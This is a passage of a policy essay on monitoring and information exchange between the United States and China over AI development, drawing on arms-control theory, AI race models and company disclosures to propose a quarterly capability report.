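Coe and Vaynman also calculate when an agreement can last without inspections, because spies and satellites are good enough. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival notices one that has not yet succeeded. Let *k* be the cost of the effort, *G* what success would gain, and *S* the total value the agreement saves the two sides. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, an agreement is possible when:

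[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Suppose λ is 10 percent, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of noticing, the agreement has to save about 2.9 to be worth keeping, but at 60 percent it has to save only 1.25. Better information can therefore make a less valuable agreement worth keeping, provided gathering it does not also help the rival attack.

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had no banned weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that Iraq had given up its weapons, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. But the great powers agreed to limit their largest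 warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

The theory assumes that the two states have conflicting interests and that the monitored one would arm without an agreement. Both assumptions fit the United States and China reasonably well, though a government that feared losing control of AI might hold back even without an agreement. The trade-off is also harder for AI than for missiles in one respect, because an inspector who reads training code might learn how to build better AI, which is not a risk when inspectors only count missiles.

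Some disclosures are much riskier than others. An attacker could learn little about where to strike from a general capability score, but detailed results on hacking and cyber defence might reveal which weaknesses a country cannot yet find in its own networks. Plan A would expose the most, partly on purpose, so that each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement failed.

In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to try arms control. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive monitoring. Washington and Beijing look more like the second group, which suggests that a few voluntary reports might not satisfy either for long.

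### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race riskier

Information can be dangerous even if nobody can use it to attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ. The team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

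A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

If every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions and faces an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it took more, the second team would have a reason to take fewer and overtake it. A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win and can take more precautions, even if a rival is close behind.

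For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but the United States and China both have a fair idea of how capable their own companies are, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing both sides' capabilities increases the danger in two rows, makes no difference in one, and reduces the danger where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a team a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more in that case and keep their secrets when enmity is greater or skill matters more. They add that secrecy can make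 it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

One assumption does much of the work. The team with the best score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest in which luck also matters. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *x*, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × *x*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so the state has less reason to take the risk.

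Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when small advantages are highly decisive. In the example they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m*, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6, and more dangerous above that.

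Openness about the pace of development can calm a rival or spur it on, and the Cold War provides examples of both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds of them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet production. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate figures might have prevented much of the American build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, quickly changed his mind.

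Whether openness would calm a rival in AI depends on how much a small lead matters. The American lead is only a few months, so openness would confirm that the race is close. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that automated research could turn a small lead into dominance, *m* is high, and revealing the gap could make both countries more reckless. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a lead of a few months matters little and openness is more likely to help.

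However, neither race model includes an agreement. The teams learn how strong their rivals are, but they can't promise to stop or check whether anyone has stopped. A side that learns its rival is five months ahead may well speed up, but it has a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped at an agreed level.

### What the follower learns

Plan A would publish both results and methods, though it's possible to publish results alone. METR's staff member concedes in the blog post that this would require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, though some of that lead comes from computing power. Plan A uses rough guesses to compare three ways of organising research. In the first, nearly everything is public. In the second, researchers and inspectors work inside a secure site and release edited reports. In the third, they can't leave the site or send out any information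 except finished models.

The last column of the table gives an example, assuming that declared projects find methods that make training ten times cheaper and that the leaked fraction applies to the number of times the cost halves.

| How open the research is | Share of new methods that leak | Efficiency gained by a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Edited reports | 47% | 3.0 times |
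| Sealed site | 14% | 1.4 times |

On these figures, a secret project would have more than three times as much effective computing power under full openness as under the strictest secrecy. Plan A mainly proposes slowing the invention of new methods, so that there is less to leak. If declared projects only halved the computing power needed for training, the same fractions would give the secret project a gain of 1.6 times under full openness and 1.1 times under the strictest secrecy. Plan A also describes near-perfect secrecy as extremely hard to achieve, because researchers can memorise a good idea and take it home.

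Openness may also change a follower's behavior by helping it catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races to use risky technology, finds that a moderately hostile or less capable follower uses such a technology only once it has caught up with the leader. By that reasoning, a leader that publishes its methods could help cause an accident that secrecy would have delayed.

Sharing could instead be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For example, the United States might offer methods for medicine or for making AI safer if China stayed below a limit on automated research. This would reward the follower for its restraint, which one-sided publication doesn't do because the follower gets the methods regardless. But when being first is worth a great deal, such a pact can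 prevent a race in the model only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion who wants to restrict the sharing of advanced methods points out that Google helped its competitors by publishing its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. But he accepts that an American ban on sharing such methods with foreigners would encourage other governments to spend more on their own research.

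### What companies disclose now

Two American companies published figures on automated research in September 2026. Anthropic estimated in its index that Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the direction of the work.

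A rival government could not rely on either figure. Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A company might exaggerate its automation to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. The two companies also measured different things, so nobody can tell from their reports which one is moving faster.

If Beijing believed the figures, they might alarm it, because a rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months could suggest that automation was fast approaching the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. But the figures would also give a worried government time to ask questions before acting, time it would not have if it learned of the automation only when a much stronger model appeared.

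Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, could make its figures on the pace of development more believable. Anthropic promised to admit them when Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The practice has barely begun. In METR's first such exercise, one METR employee tested a company's systems from the inside for three weeks and could not tell even his own manager how it was going.

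An American organisation's checks on an American company might reassure the American public more than the Chinese government. The company could limit what the organisation published, and Beijing might suspect that both were protecting America's lead. Beijing would trust evaluators it had chosen itself, but Washington would be unlikely to let them in. The two governments could perhaps agree on evaluators from a third country, who would report only a few results without revealing the company's methods.

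Chinese companies say less than American ones about how far they have automated their research, but many publish technical reports and the weights of their models. The reports have the same weakness as the American indices, and DeepSeek's claims for V4 Pro were too generous by CAISI's measure. But CAISI could check those claims, because anyone can download the model and test it.

Open weights are therefore the most trustworthy evidence of pace that either country now offers. They prove a company can build a model at least as good as the one it released, and a series of releases shows how quickly its models are improving. They don't show how much the company spent, what it is training next or whether it is holding back a better model. This evidence will become less useful if Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, as some have begun to do.

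### What a first exchange could contain

The two governments could start with a short report that each gave the other every three months, at the same time. It might contain:

- whether any model in the country, released or not, had passed an agreed level of capability;
- the share of computing power that the largest companies used for research, rounded to the nearest 10 percent;
- how many months ahead the best internal model was of the best public one;
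- the share of an agreed list of research tasks that AI could complete without help.

Each country would give a yes or no answer on whether its AI systems were below an agreed capability level, rather than exact scores, because race models suggest that exact scores are dangerous when rivals are close. If both were below the level, each would learn that the other was keeping to the limit, but not how narrow the gap between them was. Public models already reveal some of this information, but unreleased ones do not. The reports would leave out methods, weights and data centre locations, so they would give little help to anyone planning an attack or trying to copy the systems.

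Each side could supply some of the test questions for the other's testing agency to run. The agency could lie about the results, but once a company released the model, the country that supplied the questions could run them itself and compare the scores. This would probably expose a false report within months if the company released the model unchanged, though perhaps never if it kept the model secret. The delay is a serious weakness when the lead is only a few months.

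The US government would need information about the pace of AI development before it could share any with China. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If such a law also covered capability and computing power, it could give American officials information to exchange.

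The governments would also have to agree beforehand what happens after a "yes". If Beijing reported that a model had passed the agreed level and Washington responded by removing limits on its own companies, the exchange would speed up the race. A safer rule would be for the country that passed the level to stop training that model while the two sides met, and for the other to hold back until the meeting ended. That would be a small agreement on mutual restraint, and each government would need a way to check that the other had stopped.
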